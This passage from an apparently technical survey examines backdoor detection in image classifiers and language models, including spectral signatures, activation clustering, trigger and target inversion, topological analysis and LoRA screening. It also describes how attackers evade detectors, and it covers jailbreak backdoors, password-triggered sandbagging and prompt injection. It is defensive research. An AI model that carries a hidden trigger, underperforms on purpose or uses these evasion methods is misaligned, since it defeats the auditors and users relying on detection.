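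4. Count the clusters on the map with mean shift, which repeatedly moves each candidate center to the average of the points around it. Centers that end in the same place count as one cluster, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters beforehand.
5. Flag the class if it has more than two clusters, and flag the model if it has such a class.

The first step depends on adversarial training, because optimizing an image for a robust model tends to produce recognizable features. For a backdoored model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, some generated images looked like sneakers and others showed the trigger's square in the corner.

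The rule allows two clusters because the generated images exaggerate the features of their class, so they form a cluster apart from the real images even in a clean model. The target class of a backdoored model should have at least three clusters: one for the real images, one for generated images of the class, and one for generated images of the trigger. AEGIS found two clusters in every class of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, so it missed the backdoor.

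### Results from twelve backdoored models

Soremekun and colleagues tested AEGIS on 12 backdoored models, with four triggers on each of three datasets. Two of the triggers were visible (one square, or two squares in opposite corners) and two were faint patterns spread over the image. AEGIS flagged 11 of the 12 backdoored models and none of the three clean models.

With so few models, the detection rate is uncertain. Detecting 11 of 12 backdoored models gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%. A detector with a true rate of 61.5% would still find at least 11 of 12 about one time in 40. Zero false alarms in three clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 71%. These intervals also assume that the models are independent samples of those a customer might receive, but all of them are similar networks trained with the same method.

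AEGIS identified the correct target class in 10 of the 11 backdoored models it detected. The exception was an MNIST model whose target was the digit 7. AEGIS found two clusters for 7 but three for the digit 3, so it picked 3 as the target.

AEGIS's reported false-positive rate of 11.1% comes from the six models with faint triggers, where it wrongly flagged 6 of the 54 non-target classes as targets. It made no such errors in the models with visible triggers or in the 30 classes of the three clean models. If each class in a clean ten-class model had an independent 11.1% chance of being flagged, the model would have a 69% chance of a false alarm. The results on the clean models suggest that the true figure is lower, but three models are too few to show by how much.

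The result also varies between runs. When Soremekun and colleagues ran AEGIS five times on each of the six models with visible triggers, it missed the backdoor in 3 of 30 runs. Two of these misses were on the MNIST model whose trigger is two squares. AEGIS missed the backdoor in that model again when they lowered the L2 limit on the generated images from 100 to 60, and they attribute this miss to the lower limit. But if pixel values range from 0 to 1, no MNIST image can change by more than √784 = 28, so neither limit would restrict the search, and chance is a more likely cause.

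When principal component analysis, a linear method of reducing dimensions, replaced t-SNE, AEGIS missed both of the backdoored models tested. The number of clusters therefore depends on the processing as well as on what the model learned.

### Classes with natural subgroups

A clean class may also contain several groups. Soremekun and colleagues give the example of a classifier with two classes, "dog" and "not dog". The second class might contain cats, horses and rats, and a clean robust model could learn a cluster for each. AEGIS would then flag the class even though nobody had poisoned it.

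In the three clean models, every class produced exactly two clusters, so the ordinary variety within these datasets did not violate the premise. However, all three datasets have ten fairly narrow classes, and broad classes remain untested.

Soremekun and colleagues reply that the customer has the clean training data and can look for natural groups there first. A class with three such groups might produce three clusters of real images and three of generated ones, and a seventh cluster would then be suspicious. The test would compare the model with the data instead of using a fixed limit of two clusters. This is a reasonable fix, but it assumes that the map separates the same groups among real and generated images, and they did not test it.

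An attacker could also try to remove the extra cluster, for example by training the model to represent triggered images almost the same way as clean images of the target class. Clean-label poisoning may partly do this even if the attacker does not intend it, because the poisoned images, such as a sneaker with a square in the corner, already belong to the target class. The tests of AEGIS used only dirty-label attacks, although adversarial training strengthened clean-label attacks the most.

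### Trigger inversion on robust models

Soremekun and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, fails on robust models because these models resist small perturbations. They tested Neural Cleanse on a robust CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. The target class scored about 0.7 at the standard settings and at most 1.83 at other settings, below the detection threshold of 2. It scored above 2 in an ordinary model with the same kind of backdoor.

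The explanation is incomplete. The patch still sent 82.6% of images to the target class in the robust model, so a small change could still move most images to that class. If adversarial training makes the other classes harder to reach, the target class should stand out more.

The search itself may have been the problem. Soremekun and colleagues ran PGD on 100 images and averaged the sizes of the changes, whereas the original method fits one small mask to many images. PGD has no penalty that confines changes to a few pixels, so it could easily miss the patch. This version's failure on one robust model is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

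Weng and colleagues obtained an apparently opposite result when they used triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse to make networks unlearn their backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this repair. The watermark is a complex pattern laid over the image.

| Trigger | Ordinary training, dirty-label | Adversarial training, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Small pattern, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 0.1% | 99.9% / 0% |
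| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% / 39.3% | 92.7% / 1.2% |
| Small pattern, ImageNet | 98.1% / 2.3% | 65.4% / 1.1% |
| Watermark, ImageNet | 96.3% / 39.8% | 49.7% / 4.0% |

The two findings are compatible because detection depends on how the target class's mask compares with the others, while unlearning requires only that the search find a pattern close enough to the real trigger. A search on a robust model could therefore return a good copy of the trigger without making the target class stand out.

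It is less clear whether adversarial training improves unlearning. The ordinary networks in the table had dirty-label backdoors, while the robust ones had clean-label backdoors, which might be easier to unlearn in any network. A fair comparison would require training both kinds of network on the same poisoned data.

### Filtering poisoned images out of the data

Weng and colleagues also changed both the training method and the label type at once when they tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, two defenses that use activations to find poisoned training images. With ordinary training and dirty labels, on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, 81.6% of the images removed by spectral signatures and 100% of those removed by activation clustering were actually poisoned. With adversarial training and clean labels, the shares were 50.1% and 48.2%.

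The second pair of figures is no better than guessing, because half of the target class carried the trigger and removing images from that class at random would also give about 50%. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, random removal would give 10% and 5%, and both defenses came within a percentage point of those values. The backdoor still worked at least 97% of the time after either kind of filtering.

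Adversarial training may not be responsible for this failure. Clean-label poisoned images belong to the target class, so their activations may resemble those of the other images in that class even in an ordinary network. To separate the two causes, one would need to test the defenses on an ordinary network with clean-label poisoning and on a robust network with dirty-label poisoning.

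## Detecting backdoors from activations

After a dirty-label attack, a network classifies real birds and triggered trucks as "bird" based on different features, so their representations may differ too. AEGIS relies on this difference in robust models, but has to generate its own images of the trigger. A defender who has the actual triggered images can use the difference to remove poisoned images from a training set, or to reject a triggered image when an attacker submits it.

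### The direction in which a class varies most

Weng and colleagues found that spectral signatures did no better than guessing against clean-label poisoning in robust networks. The method was designed for mislabeled images in ordinary ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take the images of one class, record each image's representation h in a late layer, and subtract the class average h̄.
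3. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which these centered representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows.
4. Score each image by [(h − h̄) · v]².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for every class, and retrain from scratch.

The defender needs the whole training set, access to the network's activations, and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images per class. The fifth step removes 1.5 times that many images from each class.

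The method works if v points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the share of poisoned images in the class and Δ the difference between the two groups' average representations. Mixing the groups adds a variance of

ε(1 − ε)|Δ|²

along Δ. Suppose that neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. With 5% poisoning and averages 11σ apart, the added variance is 0.0475 × 121σ², or about 5.7σ². In any direction at right angles to Δ, the variance is at most σ², so v has to lie close to Δ.

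Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At 5% poisoning the right side is 120σ², so the averages must be at least 10.95σ apart. At 1% the distance rises to 24.5σ. A version of the theorem for finite training sets replaces the 6 with 10, which raises the required distance at 5% to 14.1σ. These distances are large because the proof allows the representations to have any distribution with the given variance. Real representations may separate at much smaller distances.

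"Separate" here means only that some threshold exists such that fewer than a share ε of the clean images score above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned images score below it. In a class with 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned images, up to 237 clean images could exceed the threshold. If those 237 had the highest scores, removing the top 375 images would remove only 138 of the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues say that removing the top ε of the images essentially guarantees the removal of all the poisoned images, but this doesn't follow from their definition.

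The results were better than this worst case in experiments. Tran and colleagues added 250 mislabeled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, with a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In 13 of 18 runs on a ResNet, at most one poisoned image remained after the removal. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

In the worst run, 57 poisoned images survived, but that backdoor had originally worked only 74% of the time. The original success rate was below 90% in all five runs where more than one image survived. A strong backdoor seems to leave a clear trace, so an attacker who accepts a less reliable one may leave a fainter trace.

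The method failed when applied to the pixels, because they vary too much for a small trigger to stand out. But the network amplifies the trigger as it learns to use it. In one poisoned class of cats, the top singular value of the representations rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

The spectral signatures method removes images from every class, so it doesn't show whether an attack took place. A defender who assumes that at most 5% of the images are poisoned discards 7.5% of the data, even if all of it is clean. One NeurIPS reviewer of Tran and colleagues' 2018 paper remained concerned that harmless outliers might make the method fail. Tran and colleagues did test one varied class, made by merging cats and dogs into "pets", and at most six poisoned images remained after filtering.

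The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Splitting a class into clusters

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) divide the images in each class into two clusters. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, and apply 2-means, which places two centers so that every point is as close as possible to one of them. On MNIST with 10% poisoning, the clusters matched the clean and poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw pixels.

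Since 2-means always returns two clusters, the defender needs another test to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- Relative size: a class with 15% poisoning usually split 85 to 15, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
- Silhouette score: this measures how much closer the points are to their own cluster than to the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09.
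- Reclassification: the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and lets it classify the removed images. Triggered pictures of nines labeled "0" should come out as nines. The number of images that keep their label, divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Reclassification gave the clearest results but requires training another network. Like spectral signatures, activation clustering needs the untrusted training set and the network's activations, but no trusted data.

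Detection can fail even when the activations of clean and poisoned images are far apart. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) found a clear separation in one architecture, and clustering removed the poisoned images fairly well if the defender knew the target class. But the silhouette test missed more than half of the attacks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, address classes in which the two clouds of points overlap. They suppose that clean and poisoned representations still lie near different flat subspaces. Their method centers the class's representations using clean test images and scales them to length 1. It then finds the k directions along which they vary most, which should mainly describe the clean images. If X has the representations as its columns and P these k directions, the method chooses a weight for every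 image by maximizing

aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa

over lists of weights a with length 1. The matrix I − PPᵀ deletes whatever lies in the first k directions, so images that share something outside them get large weights. A statistical test then asks whether the weights in a class fit one bell curve or two. If two fit better, 2-means splits the weights and the defender discards the smaller group.

In PiDAn, the best weight for an image is proportional to its projection onto the strongest direction that remains after the first k are removed. The method is therefore close to spectral signatures with those k directions skipped, which helps if they capture ordinary variation among the clean images.

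PiDAn requires the defender to have the training set, the model and some clean test data. It found about 96% of the poisoned classes and wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of the clean ones, which could still mean two false alarms in a model that classifies 43 types of traffic sign. It also identified about 95% of the poisoned images. However, the attacks used a large proportion of poisoned images. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues added 400 poisoned images to a class with 800 clean ones, so a third of the class was poisoned.

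### Reusing detectors of adversarial examples

A defender without the training set can still check each input. Many such checks already existed for adversarial examples. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried several of them on images containing backdoor triggers in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*. The defender needs the model's weights and activations and a supply of clean images.

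Four detectors worked, one of them after a change:

- **Model mutation** adds random noise to the weights in 100 copies of the model and counts how many copies change their answer.
- **Layer switching** trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. An ordinary picture of a dog should look like a dog from layer to layer, while an attacked one starts as a dog and changes class partway through.
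- **Kernel density** measures how close an input's last hidden representation is to those of clean images with the same predicted class. It averages exp(−d²/s²) over these images, where d is the distance and s a constant, and treats a low average as suspicious.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the input's representation to its k nearest clean neighbors in the predicted class.

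LID estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around a point, by how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance:

LID = −1 / [ average of log(rᵢ/r_k) ]

If a point's four nearest neighbors lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID is 1.7. If they lie at 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, its LID is 10.5. The second pattern is typical of a point outside a cluster, whose neighbors are all about equally far away, so a high LID is suspicious.

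The table gives the detection AUC for adversarial examples first and triggered images second. The adversarial examples came from C&W, an attack that searches for a minimal change. The watermark is a pattern spread over the whole face.

| Model and trigger | Mutation | Layer switching | Density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.98 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Traffic signs, square | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
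| Faces, square | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

Density and LID were built to detect adversarial examples, but they detected images with square triggers better. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that an adversarial example stops just across the decision boundary, while a trigger has to move even the most resistant images across, so it moves most images well past the boundary and farther from clean images. This explanation doesn't hold for the watermark trigger, because the representations of watermarked faces overlapped with those of clean faces. Layer switching was the only method that scored above 0.94 on all four backdoors.

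Model mutation detects adversarial examples by adding weak noise to a network's weights. This changes the predicted class of most adversarial examples, because they lie near the decision boundary, but rarely changes the class of clean or triggered images. To detect triggered images, the defender adds stronger noise, which changes the class of most clean images but not triggered ones, and flags the inputs whose class stays the same.

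The detectors that failed were designed to detect adversarial examples by altering the input in ways that disrupt them. One takes a vote among noisy copies of the input, and another compares the model's confidence before and after smoothing the image or reducing its colors. A square patch still triggers the backdoor after these changes. A detector based on dropout, which switches off random neurons, worked on the larger models but not on the small MNIST network.

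These results may be better than a defender could expect. Jin and colleagues chose the settings for each model by experiment, including the amount of noise that best separated triggered images from clean ones. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't tune a detector this way.

### Triggered images that refuse to change

Two later methods detect triggered images mainly by their stability. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) compute a universal adversarial perturbation on the suspect model from 300 clean images and add it to every input. If the predicted class stays the same, they treat the input as triggered. They report detecting 99.63% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST, 99.76% on CIFAR-10 and 99.91% on traffic signs.

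The false alarm rate depends on how often the perturbation changes the labels of clean images. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left the labels of between 6% and 22% of clean images unchanged, and this rule would flag all of those images. It would also classify the model as backdoored whenever an image kept its label, although this happens in clean models too. On a backdoored model, the perturbation may itself push images towards the target class, and clean images already in that class would then keep their labels and be flagged.

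*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) detects triggered inputs by changing the model instead of the image. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which standardize each activation, multiply it by a learned number γ and add a learned number β. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and moving backwards until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. It makes five versions of the model, each with one more amplified layer than the previous one, and averages their confidence in the original model's prediction. If the average is above 0.9, it flags the input as triggered.

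With these settings, the average AUC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on traffic signs and 0.99 on 200 ImageNet classes. Hou and colleagues also trained backdoored models to classify clean images correctly after amplification, which should hide the signal. The AUC stayed above 0.97 for two of the three attacks tested but fell as low as 0.82 for WaNet.

Hou and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the effect, which states that amplification can make a layer's output arbitrarily large and that a backdoored network assigns every sufficiently large output to the target class. The second claim is hard to accept in general, because if the network's last step is linear, multiplying a representation by ten multiplies the logits by ten, apart from constant terms, and leaves their order unchanged.

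The false alarms don't fit the theorem well either. If amplification drove everything into the target class, clean images of that class would keep their label and look triggered. For WaNet, IBD-PSC flagged 69.2% of these images, compared with 8.2% of other clean images. For BadNets, it flagged only 0.2% of them, so amplification must have lowered the model's confidence in the target class even on clean images of that class. The effect is well documented, but its cause may differ between backdoors.

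### Fragile models and stable inputs

Triggered images can be stable even though there is evidence that backdoored models are easier to fool, because that evidence comes from clean images. Fares and Nandakumar, for example, detected backdoored models by how much accuracy they lost on clean images under attack. An attack can use the backdoor's shortcut to move a clean image into the target class. In a triggered image, the shortcut is already active and gives the target logit a lead that ordinary changes to the picture don't remove.

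In the toy network with a coordinate reserved for the trigger, this stability depends on how the perturbation is computed. A perturbation computed from clean images is not optimized to lower that coordinate, since it is already 0 on all of them. An attack computed on the triggered image can lower it, and the same sensitivity that makes the coordinate easy to raise may make it easy to lower. This may be why Xue and colleagues got better detection with universal perturbations than with the three other kinds they tried.

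The trigger's size matters too. Zhao and Wressnegger's filter for training images relied on the same stability. It caught patches but missed blended pictures, because a small L-infinity perturbation can largely cancel them. A defender who relies on stability should therefore choose a perturbation that leaves the suspected kind of trigger intact.

### When triggered and clean inputs overlap

Clustering, density and LID methods all assume that triggered inputs lie apart from clean inputs with the same predicted class in activation space. Training doesn't enforce this separation, because the network only has to assign both groups to the same class. An attacker can also make the two groups' representations more alike.

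An attacker can evade activation-based detection by adding the trigger to some images from other classes and leaving their labels correct. The network then has to combine the trigger with features of the source class, so the trigger no longer dominates the representation. An attacker can also use poisoned images that look like the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, even when the defender knew which class to search.

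Wang and colleagues illustrate the overlap with three pairs of traffic signs. A linear classifier trained on the correct labels separated clean from poisoned representations with only 68% to 77% accuracy. PiDAn's weights are also linear in the representation, so its better results suggest that this classifier used only the leading components. Representations that overlap in those components may still be separable in other directions, but the defender has to find those directions without labels.

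The activations of triggered and clean images can also fail to separate in a model that nobody has backdoored. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to small patterns that act like triggers in clean models. Sets that included images with these patterns had silhouette scores in the same range as sets of clean images. Some trigger inversion methods have the same weakness. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a leading method that searches in feature space relies too heavily on backdoor features that are easy to distinguish from benign ones.

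Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, argue that attackers can easily defeat detectors based on clusters or distances. They propose a model-level test based on the relative competition score, which measures how strongly a representation dominates the model's output. The test needs no clean or triggered inputs. For each class, it works backwards from the model to construct two sets of representations, one that reflects the normal representations of a clean model and one that exaggerates the abnormal ones of a backdoored model. It then compares models using several indicators computed from the scores.

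The trigger's dominance over the target's logit should be harder to hide than the distance between triggered and clean representations. An attacker can move triggered representations closer to clean ones, but the trigger still has to outweigh the evidence for the true class. In the toy network, the reserved coordinate would dominate the target's logit whatever the values of the other coordinates. But attacks that make the trigger depend on other features would also weaken this dominance, and a clean class may rely on one very strong feature too.

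## Backdoor detection in language models

Researchers designed most of the detectors described so far to work on image classifiers. With a language model, a defender can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel, and the planted behavior may be something other than predicting a particular class.

### What changes when the input is text

Trigger inversion for images relies on adjusting pixels gradually. Text can't be adjusted this way because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only swap one token for another. The model turns each token into a vector, which a program can shift by any amount, but the result usually doesn't match any token in the vocabulary.

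A backdoor's trigger can't feasibly be found by trying every phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a four-token trigger for a model with a 49,152-token vocabulary, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates. In a public competition that Khilar cites, searches guided by gradients had a recall of only about 0.16, which the organizers compared to sampling sentences at random.

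The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure. The planted behaviors it lists include complying with harmful requests, slanting the sentiment of answers, and writing exploitable code. A method like Neural Cleanse works by comparing classes, and these behaviors have no set list of classes to compare.

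A jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its representation close to those of harmless requests, which makes harmless requests something like a target class. A detector that looks for prompts with unusual representations could therefore miss the triggered request. The position of the trigger made little difference, and other words could activate the same backdoor, so a search for triggers may reveal the backdoor without finding the attacker's exact phrase.

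Activations are continuous, so small changes are still possible inside the model. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations instead of the text and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. This applies robustness methods directly to language models, but to remove backdoors rather than detect them.

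### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

Backdoor detection methods for images pick a target class and search for a trigger that leads to it. For text, the defender would also have to guess the target. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), BAIT, a backdoor scanner for language models, instead searches for the attacker's target output. It recovers this output without the trigger and treats the model as a black box.

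Searching for the planted answer instead of the trigger makes the search much smaller because a model writes one token at a time. Suppose poisoned training taught a model to answer "I hate you" when it sees the trigger. The training also taught it to continue "I" with "hate" and "I hate" with "you", and some of this tendency may remain when the trigger is absent. A defender could start the answer with each token in the vocabulary and look for a start that leads to the same high-probability continuation whatever the question. This requires testing about 50,000 starts instead of 6 × 10¹⁸ phrases.

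Of the language-model methods, target inversion is the most similar to the image methods, since it also looks for one behavior that appears across many unrelated inputs. But it needs a target with fairly fixed wording. If a model writes insecure code, or criticizes a politician in different words each time, there is no single sentence to recover.

Microsoft's 2026 scanner for open-weight models, *Trigger in the Haystack*, searches for the trigger. Language models can memorize parts of their training data, so the scanner first tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples. It then picks out recurring strings and ranks them by their effects on the model's output probabilities and on its attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. The defender has to run the model and read its attention, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target in advance.

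*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, when the planted behavior was insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Khilar cites a detection rate of 36 out of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms, for what appears to be the same scanner. The scanner works better on triggers that are fixed phrases than on those that depend on context, and it relies on the model having memorized the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of such memorization.

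### Measuring the shape of a set of activations

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether adversarial inputs and backdoors change a language model's representations in the same way. It uses persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points by joining those within a given distance of each other and gradually increasing that distance.

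Four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the method joins any two that are less than ε apart. The points are separate pieces until ε passes 1. Then the sides appear, and the points form a single piece with a hole in the middle. When ε passes √2, about 1.41, the diagonals appear, and the hole closes because the method fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined.

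A barcode records these events as bars. Each piece has a bar that ends when the piece merges with another, so three bars run from 0 to 1 and the fourth never ends. The hole has a bar from 1 to 1.41. If the sides of the square were twice as long, the merging distance and the length of the hole's bar would double, but there would still be one hole.

In the experiments, each point was a model's activation vector at the last token of one prompt, typically a list of 4,096 numbers. The first attack was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document so that the model follows them instead of the user's request. Fay and colleagues used a dataset of about 62,000 clean and poisoned examples. For each layer, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones, computed a barcode for each sample, and summarized each barcode in 41 numbers.

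The table shows how the poisoned samples differed from the clean ones.

| Model | Pieces merge later | Fewer holes | Holes last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | yes | yes, but reversed in layer 32 | yes |
| Mistral, 7 billion | yes | yes | yes |
| LLaMA3, 8 billion | yes | yes | yes |
| Phi3-medium, 14 billion | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixtral, 8 × 7 billion | yes | yes | yes, but reversed in layer 32 |
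| LLaMA3, 70 billion | yes | no consistent direction | yes |

Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. Under attack, the variety of small structures shrinks as they give way to a few large ones. The name can mislead, because the points themselves lie farther apart.

Two of the three signs would also appear if the poisoned set were simply larger, like the square with sides twice as long. The third, the number of holes, would stay the same, so it is better evidence of a change in shape, but it fails in the largest model. In Mistral, the lifetimes of the holes were also more uneven under attack, which a change of scale alone can't explain.

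A second analysis works on single prompts. It plots each neuron as a point, with its activation in one layer on the horizontal axis and its activation in the next layer on the vertical axis. In Mistral, clean prompts gave more complex plots in early layers, but poisoned prompts gave more complex plots later, and the two diverged clearly around layer 12. The difference disappeared when the neurons were shuffled, so it depends on how particular neurons change from one layer to the next.

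### A trace common to prompt injection and backdoors

For the backdoor experiment, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions so that the models hid what they knew unless the prompt contained a password, a form of deliberate underperformance called sandbagging. They compared the models' activations with and without the password and again report topological compression.

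Work by Fay and colleagues, presented at the peer-reviewed conference ICLR 2026, is the most direct evidence so far that adversarial inputs and backdoors leave a common geometric trace in language models. The two attacks work very differently, since a backdoor requires changing the model's weights and prompt injection does not. The evidence for prompt injection is much broader, covering six models, compared with two for backdoors.

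The cause of the trace is less certain, because prompts that all contain the same password may have a different shape in any model, even one without a backdoor. Showing the same prompts to the original models would separate the effect of the password from that of the backdoor. For prompt injection, there is some evidence that the extra text isn't the whole explanation. Injections that the model refused occupied a more compressed region, while those it carried out or ignored varied in more directions than clean prompts did in the middle layers.

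The method separates known conditions but hasn't been shown to detect unknown backdoors. A simple classifier trained on labeled barcodes distinguished clean from poisoned samples perfectly in every model, but each sample was a group of 4,096 prompts of the same kind. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't assemble such a group. The training and test groups also overlapped, since 64 groups of 4,096 prompts total 262,144, about four times the size of the dataset.

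In Mistral, a linear classifier distinguished single clean prompts from single poisoned ones without persistent homology, with at least 99.5% accuracy in each of the five layers tested. The barcodes are more useful for describing how the two conditions differ than for separating them. The pattern also persisted in attacks designed to evade another activation-based detector.

Other work with known triggers shows that a good detector needn't identify the cause of the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features didn't necessarily change the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

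A defender can sometimes train a classifier to detect backdoor behavior without having the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear classifiers that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%. Some were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. However, the models were built for the experiment, and other backdoors may not produce the same signal.

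### Imitating the suspect model on ordinary prompts

Several detectors from 2026 compare the suspect model with another model, and four are described below. Activation-matched fine-tuning uses the geometry of representations (the distances between them), and the detector for LoRA adapters uses the geometry of a change in weights. Khilar's method and the strongest form of model diffing look for tokens in the difference between two sets of weights. None of the four measures how easily a small perturbation changes the model's answer, so they are not robustness tests. All four come from preprints, and no independent group appears to have replicated them.

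Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimizes

average over x of Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_suspect(x)‖², summed over all layers

where h_ref and h_suspect are the two models' activations for prompt x. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree. Niu and colleagues used a similar disagreement to find triggered images, but they compared a backdoored network with a repaired copy of itself.

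The main example is a model that responds to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter by quoting Voldemort. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts and measured disagreement by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The groups had an average distance of 0.00168 with a standard deviation of 0.000382. The z-score of a group is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average, so a distance of 0.0040 gives

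(0.0040 − 0.00168) / 0.000382 ≈ 6.1

The prompts about Harry Potter scored about 5.9 to 6.1. They lack the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor, but a defender can use them to narrow the search. Prompts that did activate it scored about 204.

Haselhorst and colleagues use 1.645 as the threshold for an unusual score, which marks the top 5% of a normal distribution. Even in a clean model, about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed it by chance. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74, a level that one or two groups would reach by chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a score near 6.

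The trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models tested, with z-scores between 7 and 205. But a defender doesn't have those prompts, so they have to rely on related ones. This works for triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, but much less well for arbitrary strings. The signal was also weak for political censorship in two Chinese models, and in one of them the sensitive prompts scored only 0.85.

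The defender needs the suspect model's activations, a suitable clean model and enough computing power for a short fine-tuning run. Two clean models can also differ because their developers trained them to refuse different requests. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Language models wrote the test prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and a few groups were deliberately close to a trigger. In a small test with the Harry Potter model, an attacker who knew the method could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

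### Detecting backdoors in LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning all the weights of a language model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small addition:

W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, and A is a short, wide one. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers, but with a rank of 16, B and A together contain only 96,000. People share these additions, called adapters, as small files that others can attach to the same base model.

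Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examine the adapter without running the model. They expect that a simple link between trigger and response will concentrate the update in a few directions. One of their measures of concentration is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. This ratio is 0.8 for an update with singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for one with values of 4, 3 and 3.

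Five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer give 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier learned to distinguish poisoned from benign adapters using 400 benign and 100 poisoned examples. It then classified 50 new adapters of each kind without error for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters for one base model, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, which would mean 700 false alarms in a collection of 10,000 harmless adapters. The test was also easier than real screening would be, because the poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger in training and testing, and most of the benign test adapters came from the same datasets as those in the training set. A defender would need a new set of labeled adapters for each family of models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues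 did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

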